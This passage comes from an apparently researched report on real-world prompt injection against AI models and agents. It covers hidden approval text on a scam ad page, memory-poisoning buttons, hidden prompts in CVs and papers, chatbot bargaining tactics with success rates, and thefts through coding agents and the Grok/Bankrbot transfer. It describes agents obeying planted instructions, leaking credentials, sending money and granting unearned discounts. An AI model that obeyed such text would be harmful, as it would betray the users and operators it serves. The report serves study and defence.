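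The clearest criminal case, graded only high, is a page reported by Unit 42 in December 2025 that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Advertising platforms check such pages before they accept an advert, increasingly with the help of language models. The page's author hid text telling the reviewing model that a compliance team had already validated the advert and that it should approve it. The page contained 24 separate attempts, hidden and worded in different ways, some with labels such as "Layer 1" in the code. The author may have included so many because they didn't know which version would work, or because they had copied a whole list.

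This attack makes more commercial sense than almost anything else in the scans. The seller already had a product page and a checkout, so one wrong approval would have been enough to put the scam in front of buyers, without the seller having to sell stolen data or lead an agent through a payment. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an advert reviewer in actual use. Getting past content moderation accounted for 9.5% of its cases in the report's text but 5.5% in its chart. Some of the other pages contained requests for agents to make payments. The security company Zscaler also found sites with hidden requests for cryptocurrency, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

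### Site owners who inject in self-defence

Website owners have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and AI agents do not always follow the file. Some owners have responded by putting instructions for the model in their web pages. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,141 injected instructions meant to protect personal information, on 1,501 hosts, and 2,051 that asserted copyright, on 357 hosts.

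Other instructions are meant to detect bots. One job advertisement tells AI assistants to begin any application with "I AM A BOT" and asks humans to ignore the rule. A smaller group are honeypots, or traps. One asks the agent to request a particular page and include its model name and the sum of two numbers in the request. An ordinary crawler would ignore this, so a correct answer shows that a language model is reading the site.

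Just over half of the injections were in HTTP headers, lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Most of these were in a field named "X-AI". The researchers accepted every match in a header as genuine without reviewing each one, which seems reasonable because there is no reason for a standard header to contain a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions".

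*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) later examined the headers of 217 million pages from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition for the security company Signals Corps. It found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI systems. Nearly all pointed agents to other material, most often llms.txt, a file in which a site describes itself for language models. Only 30 sites attempted an injection, 22 of them as pranks. The company also read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

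Andrews also tested Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using headers she wrote herself. The models found the instructions in them but by default did not act on them. When the user told the models to follow the site's directions, they did so in seven of nine runs. An honest user can therefore lead a model to follow a stranger's instructions that it otherwise would not follow.

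Instructions planted in self-defence can also look a lot like an attempt to steal data. In early December 2026, a developer reported that Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, had sent instructions to his AI agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) recounts that some of his ordinary queries through the company's official command-line tool returned a long block of English text. The text contained requests for the computer's login name, an email address, the public IP address and the location of the project's code, as well as the agent's task, instructions and available tools.

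The company confirmed on 2 December that it had sent such prompts. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests. It said it would use the information only for security and promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts. A high request rate does not explain everything the developer saw, because a single request with the tool's exact identifying string was enough to produce the text. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer did not supply any of the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that any agent had sent it.

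A thief preparing to attack the developer's company would have wanted much the same list. The request also came from the provider's servers through its official tool, so the agent had more reason to trust it than a comment on an unknown website. The provider's motive would not affect whether a model answered, since the model receives only the text.

### What the searches miss

No crawler would have found the Alibaba text, because the server returned it only to clients that identified themselves as the company's tool. Any website can likewise show a clean page to Common Crawl and a different one to AI agents. Some servers already check whether a visitor is an AI bot. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded the result, and 136 of them had classified the crawler that collected her data as an AI bot.

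The choice of search phrases also affects what the scans find. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections tell the model to abandon its current task, but they had searched largely for phrases that do this. Google used a language model to judge candidates, but only those that a phrase search had already selected. Neither method would reliably catch an instruction that reads like a normal request, such as one asking an assistant to copy a supplier into its reply. Khodayari and colleagues say they may also have missed text in other languages, disguised text and instructions inside images. A script assembled some of the glasses advert's hidden text after the page had loaded, so that text would not appear in the page's original source.

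A monthly crawl is also much more likely to find a protest that stays in a footer for years than a scam page that is online for three days. The main dataset is from October 2025, more than a year ago, and agents have become far more common and capable since then.

For these reasons, Khodayari and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound. The scans are good evidence that few people were trying to steal data by leaving crude instructions on long-lived public pages. They are much weaker evidence about careful attackers, and they don't cover email, shared documents or pages behind a login. The stranger who wants invoices from the mail assistant would send an email, which no public archive would contain.

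Social media is mostly missing too, because the large networks block crawlers or require an account. Google said people had observed injections there and promised a separate study, which it had apparently not published by early December 2026. The closest substitute is research on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write the posts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a dataset of activity on the site, contains 9,247 posts that its compilers counted as prompt injection. In a master's research paper, *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026) counted 13,799 injections in 137,014 items, about one in ten, and found that a single prolific agent had distorted an earlier sample.

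One in ten is thousands of times the rate on the open web. The two rates are based on different definitions, and Moltbook is unusual, with nearly two thirds of the archived posts about cryptocurrency. Still, we would expect a higher rate there if people plant more instructions where they know models will read them.

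## What do marketers, applicants and customers gain by manipulating models?

About one in ten of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web promoted a product or a website. The people who write such text usually run ordinary businesses. Like job applicants and customers, they already deal openly with whoever relies on the model, so they don't have a thief's difficulty in turning a successful attack into money. An applicant whom a model ranks first has most of what he or she wanted. But someone must still buy the product, offer the job or honour the refund, and there is little evidence about that last step.

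### Companies that write to an assistant's memory

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant, such as Copilot or ChatGPT, with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it can also include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Assistants with a memory feature store such instructions and use them in later conversations, so one click could influence a recommendation weeks later. Microsoft (2026) calls this "recommendation poisoning".

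The route gives the marketer an advantage over someone who hides text in a web page. The marketer's text arrives as the user's own message and carries the user's authority, so a model that ignored every instruction in web pages might still obey it.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies came from 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Many prompts asked the assistant only to remember a site as an authoritative source, while the most aggressive contained full marketing copy. Microsoft didn't count clicks or altered memories, so its figures don't show how many people the companies reached.

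The technique costs very little. A free software package, CiteMET, supplies the code for the buttons. Its promoters describe it as a growth hack for search engine optimisation, the work of making websites easier to find through search engines. A developer can install it in an afternoon, and each extra visitor costs nothing. If a firm spends $500 on the work and earns $1,000 from a new client, that one client covers the cost, even if thousands of assistants don't follow the instruction.

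Nobody has shown that the buttons win clients. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented story about a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on a poisoned assistant's advice, but it did not measure any change in sales. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several tricks no longer worked on Copilot. Microsoft sells an assistant and tools that can detect the links behind these buttons, so it has commercial reasons to stress the threat and to say that its own product resists it.

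Experiments with other kinds of promotional text show that it can change what models recommend. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, describes a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labelled advert raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of work at Cornell Tech, reports that 13 planted words put a recommendation into 38% to 51% of sessions with AI research agents. In the drug test, the model read the advert along with the question. Influencing answers through an assistant's memory is harder, because the promotional line must still be there when the user asks about the right kind of product.

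The legal risk seems low. CSO Online's *Companies are using 'Summarize with AI' to manipulate enterprise chatbots* (2026) described the technique as "currently legal", though no court appears to have ruled on it. Search penalties could do more damage. In May 2026 Google extended the wording of its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results, and Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that Google may act against offending sites. A company that depends on search traffic could lose much more from a lower ranking than it gains from a "Summarize with AI" button. But the policy covers only Google Search, not what is stored in Copilot's or ChatGPT's memory.

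### Hidden text in CVs

Job applicants can hide text in a CV by making it white or microscopic, so that software reads it but a recruiter doesn't see it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched for such text in 196,682 real CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company (*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, 2026). Their detector first looked for text that was tiny or matched its background, then used a language model to judge whether the applicant had meant to manipulate the screening. It flagged 2,030 CVs, or about 1%.

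The researchers call this a lower bound, but their checks show it could be too high or too low. They estimated that 14% of the detector's hits were false alarms. To look for missed cases, they read 100 CVs that two detectors had passed as clean and found nothing hidden. With a sample that small, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, more than the 1% that the detector caught.

More than 90% of the hidden text consisted of skills, job requirements and other keywords, with no instruction to a model. Applicants were already hiding keywords to get past word-matching software in 2019, before employers commonly used language models. Only about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained an instruction such as a demand to recommend the candidate, based on the percentages for the two sets of CVs. None used the machine-generated strings of nonsense that researchers have developed to manipulate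 models more reliably.

The paper's abstract reports a noticeable rise over the past one to two years, but in its longest series the share of CVs with hidden text rose and then fell. The share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The number of such CVs in hireEZ's applicant-matching product still grew, because applications grew faster than the share fell.

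Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got an interview. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the possible gain. It had two models rank pools of ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job. When all ten applicants were equally qualified, a CV with an added instruction to rank its applicant first rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. An applicant in such a pool starts at an average rank of 5.5, so a gain of 4.1 places puts the applicant at or near the top almost every time.

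Weaker applicants gained even more with DeepSeek. In pools where half the applicants had ten years of experience and half had five, an instruction lifted a less experienced applicant by 6.5 places on average. These applicants also have the least to lose, since an employer who rejects their CV for cheating would often have rejected it anyway. In the equally qualified pools, the advantage with DeepSeek almost disappeared once about 80% of the applicants had added the text.

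The test used small, cheap or older models and simplified CVs, and it had no filter for hidden text. Employers can add one. The detector that Zhang and colleagues used for their count costs about $0.0001 per CV, or $20 for the whole collection, and hireEZ has built it into its product. The researchers suspect that fear of detection explains the decline after 2024, but they don't know what employers did to the applicants they caught.

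### Papers written for an AI reviewer

Scientific conferences rely on researchers to review one another's papers, and some reviewers pass the work to a chatbot. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions for these chatbots in their papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a review outline in which the strengths were outstanding and the weaknesses trivial. Much of the wording was identical, so authors probably copied it from one another.

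The true number is probably higher, because authors can hide text in the version they send to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper. One author told the press that the hidden text was a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this excuse because all 18 hidden instructions asked for praise, while a real trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper.

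Hidden instructions often work in experiments. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, added them to about 500 accepted papers and found substantial changes in the scores that a model gave. Lin cites another experiment in which the average score rose from 5.34 to 7.99, but he found no effect in his own test, where the user had explicitly asked for criticism. Rewording a paper is safer for its author because it leaves no hidden text to find, but the gain is smaller. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points.

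An author's instruction can work only if a reviewer gives the paper to a model and submits its output. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) came close to measuring how often this happens. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling a model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). In tests, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. This is far above the 1% to 4% that Khodayari and colleagues measured on web pages, probably because a phrase fits naturally into a review, whereas random numbers don't belong in a summary.

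The organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. They rejected 497 papers linked to these reviewers. The trap catches only reviews in which a model read the paper and followed the trap's instructions, so 1% is a rough value for a × s in the profit formula. At that rate, a paper with four reviews would have about a 4% chance of getting one that the author had swayed. The real chance is probably higher, since the count leaves out reviewers who were allowed some use of models, and the trap was public knowledge for most of the review period. The swayed review would still have to outweigh the others.

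The penalty for hiding prompts in papers has grown much faster than the likely gain. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics*, the organisers found a handful of accepted papers with hidden prompts in 2025. They called this misconduct but let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away. Under the later rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, one such paper can lead to the rejection of everything its authors have submitted, even if some of them knew nothing about the hidden prompt. The organisers may also give offenders' names to other conferences that ask. An author with five papers under review would risk all five for a small chance of improving one review of one paper.

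Reviewers can also easily find hidden text by accident. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, set similar traps for its reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Sören Auer noticed the text after converting a paper to Word and at first rejected the paper, thinking its authors had added the text. Reviewers who know about the organisers' traps may now be slower to suspect an author. ICLR (2026), a third conference, received 19,525 valid submissions and reported problems with invented references and AI-written reviews, but did not mention hidden prompts from authors. This is only weak evidence that such prompts were rare, because ICLR did not report searching for them.

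Courts have punished people more severely. Jetstream Security's *A Court Just Fined Lawyers for Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers about $16,000 for an instruction hidden in white text on a white background, which the court's AI detected. In August 2026 a man suing the New York Bariatric Group lost his right to file documents electronically after hiding commands in three-point white type. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) says this is believed to be the first such sanction in the United States. Court filings are a poor place to hide instructions because the litigant signs them and the opposing side has every reason to inspect them.

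### Customers who bargain with chatbots

A customer can openly ask a support chatbot for an undeserved refund. Unlike the sender of a planted email, the customer sees at once whether the request worked and can try again with different words.

Jingyu Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested this kind of direct injection in ten customer-service roles, including an airline, a hotel, a bank and a car dealer. Each role had ten attack scripts, and five models replied once to each script. Two models scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far it gave the customer what they wanted, and scores of 4 and 5 counted as successes.

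In the benchmark, manipulation succeeded most often against the airline role, at about 56%, followed by the hotel at 28%. The rates for the bank, the car dealer and an electronics shop were between 13% and 17%, and those for the health, housing and second-hand marketplace roles were between 2% and 6%. After adjustment for differences between roles and judges, DeepSeek v3.2 gave way most often, at 26.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 22.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 14.0%, GPT-4o at 8.5% and Claude Opus 4.1 at 6.5%.

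| Tactic | What the customer does | Adjusted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Divides the request into parts that look harmless | 26.2% |
| Added pressure or triggers | Appends odd text, a link or a demand to act | 19.3% |
| Role play | Poses as a manager or gives the chatbot a new role | 12.3% |
| Disguise | Encodes the request or breaks up its wording | 12.3% |
| Overriding the rules | Tells the chatbot to forget its instructions | 10.2% |

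These rates are weak evidence of how much money customers could gain. A reply could score 4 by agreeing to the request while admitting that the chatbot could not carry it out. None of the chatbots had tools, so even a reply that scored 5 was only text. In most roles, the chatbot was told to follow company policy but wasn't given the policy, and the airline chatbot had no fare rules. Some scripts asked for medical records or other guests' details, which would not save an ordinary customer money. The two judging models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were also tested, so they scored their own replies.

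The best-known real case happened in December 2023, when Chris Bakke, a technology executive, got the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree to sell him a new Tahoe for one dollar and to call the offer legally binding. The screenshots spread widely, but he did not get the car.

Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that he could claim a reduced fare after the flight. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$800 in damages, interest and fees. Moffatt hadn't manipulated the chatbot. A customer who had tricked it would have a weaker claim, because courts don't usually hold sellers to an offer that the buyer knew was a mistake.

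Customers can cause losses more easily when the model controls prices. In Project Vend, a 2025 Anthropic experiment, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, which was part of why the shop lost money. The sums were small and the customers knew it was an experiment, but the model granted the discounts itself, so nobody had to honour a promise afterwards. In the profit formula, this control over prices raises q, the chance that an obedient model leads to a gain. An operator can lower q by capping what the chatbot may give away.

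Most businesses would have little reason to publicise a refund that a customer talked their chatbot into giving, and might record it as goodwill, so the shortage of public cases is weak evidence that such refunds are rare. A customer who succeeds risks a closed account, or a fraud complaint if they lied about an order, and can usually repeat the trick only a few times under one name. Wider losses would require the customer to share a method that worked for everybody.

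### Are these the commonest attackers who act for gain?

Where anyone has counted, manipulation by marketers and applicants is more common than attempted theft. On the web, promotional instructions far outnumber attempts to steal data. Even counting only CVs that contain an actual instruction, the rate is one in 1,400, nearly 90 times the rate of injections of any kind on Common Crawl's pages. An applicant knows that software will probably read the CV, while the owner of an obscure website can only hope that a model visits. However, nobody has published a comparable count of thieves' emails or of customers' conversations with chatbots.

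Hidden prompts are free to place, which explains this pattern better than low penalties do. Authors and litigants now risk far more than marketers do, yet some have used hidden prompts, perhaps because they had not heard of the penalties or did not expect anyone to look. Philosophy News quotes an unnamed researcher who only learned that a hidden prompt was misconduct when a conference rejected the paper.

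Most of these people may be gaining nothing. None of the studies traced a sale, an interview or an accepted paper to a planted instruction, and the clearest customer success produced only a screenshot. The number of attempts doesn't show that the tricks work, because someone who spends five minutes on white text has little reason to check the result. Useless tricks can therefore spread as easily as useful ones. Baxi and colleagues' results also suggest that a trick that does work will become less useful as others adopt it, although an honest applicant would still be worse off as the only one not using it.

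## When have thieves hijacked AI agents, and what did they get?

By early December 2026, there were only a handful of public cases in which a thief had hijacked an AI agent and obtained something he or she could spend, sell or use. Most of the victims were programmers, and the thieves mostly took credentials such as passwords, keys and tokens (strings of characters that let a program log in without a password). One thief misled a model into sending $150,000 to $200,000 in cryptocurrency, but reportedly gave most of it back.

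The evidence for these attacks varies in strength. Researchers have demonstrated some attacks only in tests on their own accounts. People outside research have attempted others, but with no known victims. A few attacks succeeded and caused a loss, which includes stolen money, working credentials or private data, whether or not the thief made a profit.

### Shown by researchers only

The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential material and put the material into the web address of an image. The employee's software would then load the image automatically,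 sending the material to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

EchoLeak resembles the earlier example of a stranger who sends a mail assistant instructions to forward invoices. It shows that every technical step of such an attack could work on a widely used product, but not that a thief could have made money from it.

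Researchers have kept finding attacks of this kind. In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that a malicious browser extension could get Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, to read a user's Gmail, as Constantin reports. The assistant waited for a click before starting certain tasks but did not check that the click came from a person, so six lines of code could fake one.

Counts of "documented attacks" often mix studies with real incidents. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and real incidents and divided attacks into seven stages, from getting text into the prompt to the final theft or damage. Their abstract says that at least 21 went through four or more stages, while their introduction says at least 15. Both figures show that attacks have become more elaborate, but they don't measure the number of victims.

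### Coding agents

Coding agents attract thieves because the agents can run commands on computers that hold the keys to a company's code and cloud accounts. Most of the attacks on them went through npm, a public registry where programmers get packages of JavaScript code, or GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package reaches everyone who installs it, with almost no extra work per victim.

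The most damaging case started on 26 August 2025 with Nx, a software build tool downloaded millions of times a week. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the attacker exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub tasks, stole its npm publishing token and released versions of Nx containing malware. These versions stayed online for just over five hours (Kurmi, 2025).

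The malware collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other secrets from each infected computer and posted them in a new public repository, or project folder, under the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with approval checks switched off and prompted it to list files that might contain cryptocurrency wallets or other secrets. The malware was already running on the computer and gave the agent its instructions just as the user would have, so this was not an indirect prompt injection.

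The AI tools added little to what the thieves stole. GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted 366 computers on which the malware had tried to use an AI tool, and only 95 produced the list it asked for. Wiz found that Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. One version of the prompt described the search as authorised security testing, which caused refusals instead of preventing them. Default settings that confined Gemini to the current project folder blocked almost a quarter of its runs. Many other searches returned only harmless files belonging to Nx. The 20,000 files that Wiz saw leaked contained fewer than 100 working secrets, and Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency data.

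The ordinary malware did much more damage. Wiz counted over 1,700 users with leaked secrets, and GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets, about half of them still valid. On 28 August, in a second wave that needed no AI, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make their victims' private repositories public. This exposed another 11,168 valid secrets by GitGuardian's count. Wiz reported over 6,700 exposed repositories, while GitGuardian reported 10,767.

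Nobody has shown what the attackers earned. By posting the secrets on GitHub, they avoided setting up a server that investigators might trace, but anyone else could take them too. GitHub was slow to cancel the stolen tokens, and almost 90% still worked more than a day after it had removed the repositories that exposed them.

A month before the Nx attack, somebody using the name lkmanka58 added a malicious prompt to Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code. The prompt contained instructions to delete local files, cloud storage, servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says the attacker exploited a GitHub token with excessive permissions. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the change to 13 July and its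 release to 17 July, a week before Amazon published a clean version.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, concluded that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and that no customer's systems had changed. TechRadar notes that some researchers disputed the claim that the code could not run. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that the attacker wanted to warn users about the product's weak security. Deleting files would have given the attacker nothing to sell, so this was attempted sabotage rather than theft.

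The Cline case of February 2026 is the clearest example of planted text leading an agent to give up a valuable credential. Cline is a coding agent, and its developers used a Claude model to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could file a report, and the model read each one automatically. Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that instructions in a report could make the model run commands and expose the project's publishing tokens. Khan reported the flaw to the developers on 1 January, according to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction of the attack. Before he published it, someone else noticed his public test and used the same method to steal the tokens.

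On 17 February the attacker used a stolen token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), a security advisory, shows that the only addition was a line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of 4,000 downloads. This is not a count of machines, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download the same package several times.

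At first the link to Khan's discovery was only a suspicion. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the culprit and the aim were unclear, and quoted a researcher who considered the impact low because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Cline's investigation later traced the breach to the flaw in its bug-sorting agent, according to a summary by Plushcap. The attacker could run code on thousands of programmers' computers and used that access to install OpenClaw, which is free software. This counts as a successful attack that caused a loss, since Cline lost a working credential, but there is no sign that anyone made money.

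In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the company's security product had stopped Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from installing a known malicious package on a customer's computer. The instructions to install it came from a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder. Programmers use files with this name to give an agent standing instructions for a project, and Codex reads them automatically in trusted folders. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it also contained instructions to change Codex's settings and connect it to a tool server chosen by the attacker.

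The planted file was a real attempt at an attack, but nobody knows how it got there. Forever Security showed that a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Only researchers have demonstrated this delivery method, and there is no evidence that a website was used in this case. When the company reproduced the attack, Codex ran the specified program in more than 90% of attempts, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Claude Code followed a similar file, written by the researchers, in about half the tests. These rates are far higher than the 1% to 4% at which models followed planted text in ordinary web pages, probably because agents are supposed to follow instruction files.

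Forever Security says that about half of its customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder. The company sells protection against such attacks and measured only its own customers, so the share among all programmers may be quite different.

### Malicious add-ons

An easier way to get instructions into an agent is to persuade its owner to install them as a skill. Skills are small packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that teach an agent a new task. Anyone can publish one in a public repository, as with browser extensions.

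*Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) summarises the July 2026 threat report from the security company ESET, which examined 900,000 skills. During the first half of the year, the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000. Malicious skills could steal data, install malware or override the user's instructions. One set offered legitimate security testing but could also steal credentials and keep access to the computer.

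About one skill in 300 was therefore malicious, compared with one web page in 124,000 that contained a planted instruction in the Common Crawl study. The two searches used different criteria, but that can't easily explain a gap of about 400 times. A skill also gives a thief more than a web page does, because the user has chosen to install it and may let it run code. The fivefold growth is harder to interpret, since the total number of skills may have grown quickly too. ESET's figures include tools offered openly to criminals, and Palmer gives no number of victims or losses. The figures are good evidence of real-world attempts, but they don't show that any theft succeeded.

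The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes codexui-android, an npm package that let programmers control Codex through a web page. The package worked as advertised, but for about a month in mid-2026 it also sent each user's Codex login tokens to an attacker's server. One of these tokens did not expire, so the attacker could keep using the account indefinitely. Two Android apps with over 60,000 combined downloads stole tokens in the same way. The number of people affected is unknown.

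The Codex model played no part in this theft. The package read the token file with ordinary code, so training the model to resist planted instructions would not have helped. The same was true on 29 October 2026, when someone put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Hall (2026) found in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that the copy tried to set up a hidden remote login on the user's computer. It was available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It sent the attacker details such as the computer's name and the user's email address, but on most Windows and Mac computers it lacked the permissions to open the remote login.

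Other malware has used the files that coding agents load automatically. The Miasma worm of June 2026 planted the same program in seven kinds of settings file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*. Just opening an infected project could start the program. Antipov's *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (July 2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a worm in npm packages that stole programmers' keys and spread through their AI assistants by posing as a tool server. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that by September a third worm, Shai-Hulud, was checking 469 places on a computer for credentials, including AI tools' settings.

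### Agents that can pay

Stealing a payment is simpler than stealing a password, because the thief does not have to find a buyer. In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint published ten instructions that had been planted on live websites. The most ambitious contained a PayPal link, a fixed amount of $5,000 and steps for an agent to complete the transfer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint's researcher considered it ready for immediate use, not a test. Another page contained a request for a secret API key, which lets a program use a paid service.

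Forcepoint named no victim of either. The request for the key may have come from an exercise, because it also told the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what contestants look for in hacking competitions. A $5,000 payment would need an agent with no spending limit and access to an account holding that much money. The owner would probably notice the loss, and PayPal could freeze the recipient's account.

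Forcepoint also found a page that directed agents to a donation link and a widely copied text that seemed to test which systems were vulnerable. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint took the shared wording as a sign of organised tooling. Underhill's account of criminals developing injection tools fits this explanation. However, most planted instructions on the web, including the pranks, are copies, so shared wording alone is weak evidence of a criminal group.

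In July 2026, Zscaler described a fake software manual that claimed a programmer's agent had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave instructions for paying in cryptocurrency. Mascellino reports that the scammers had pushed the page up in search results, where an agent working on a coding task might find it, and that the site also tried to cheat human programmers. Zscaler tested the page on its own agent with 26 different models, and the agent paid when running on four of them. A second site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling agents to treat it as the genuine site. Two models judged it legitimate when they couldn't compare it with the real site, but none did when they could.

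At $3 a sale, the scammer needs 334 payments to collect $1,000. If four visits in 26 ended in a payment, as in Zscaler's test, that would take about 2,200 visits by agents that have money and permission to spend it. Such agents were probably still uncommon in mid-2026. But the page costs little to run and also brings in money from human victims, so adding text for agents costs the scammer almost nothing. Zscaler reported no payment outside its own test, so this counts as another attempt in the wild.

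The one large theft of money by misleading a model happened on 4 May 2026. It involved Grok, the chatbot that answers posts on the social network X, and Bankrbot, a trading bot that watches X for commands and can move cryptocurrency. Zealynx's *Indirect prompt injection* explains that an attacker posted a Morse code message in a conversation with Grok. Grok translated it into English, and the translation was an instruction to Bankrbot. Within seconds, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet linked to Grok to the attacker. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values them at $150,000 to $200,000.

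The transfer is beyond doubt because it appears on a public ledger. The details of the trick are less certain, because the attacker's post disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it for *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. AMBCrypto puts the loss at about $170,000 and says the attacker reportedly returned 80% to 88% of it under public pressure, though no official statement had fully confirmed this. If the report is right, the thief kept roughly $20,000 to $34,000.

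Grok only had to translate a message, a normal task for a chatbot. The more serious mistake was in Bankrbot's design, which treated Grok's public reply as an order from the wallet's owner. A transfer limit or a second confirmation could have prevented the loss even if Grok had behaved the same way.

Some thefts from an agent's wallet don't involve misleading the model. In March 2025 a thief took 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, from AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets. The thief broke into the dashboard that AIXBT's operators used to control it and entered two transfer requests. *Six Crypto AI Agent Heists* argues against calling this prompt injection, since someone with that access could have emptied the wallet in several other ways.

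### What the successful thefts have in common

| Case | Grade | Did planted text mislead a model? | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXBT, March 2025 | Succeeded | No, the thief used the operators' dashboard | 55.5 ether |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Researchers only | Yes, in tests | None |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Attempted (sabotage) | No, the prompt was in the extension's code | None |
| Nx, August 2025 | Succeeded | No, malware started the agents | Thousands of secrets and private repositories |
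| Cline, February 2026 | Succeeded | Yes | A publishing token |
| PayPal instruction, April 2026 | Attempted | No known case | None known |
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Succeeded | Yes | $150,000–200,000, mostly returned |
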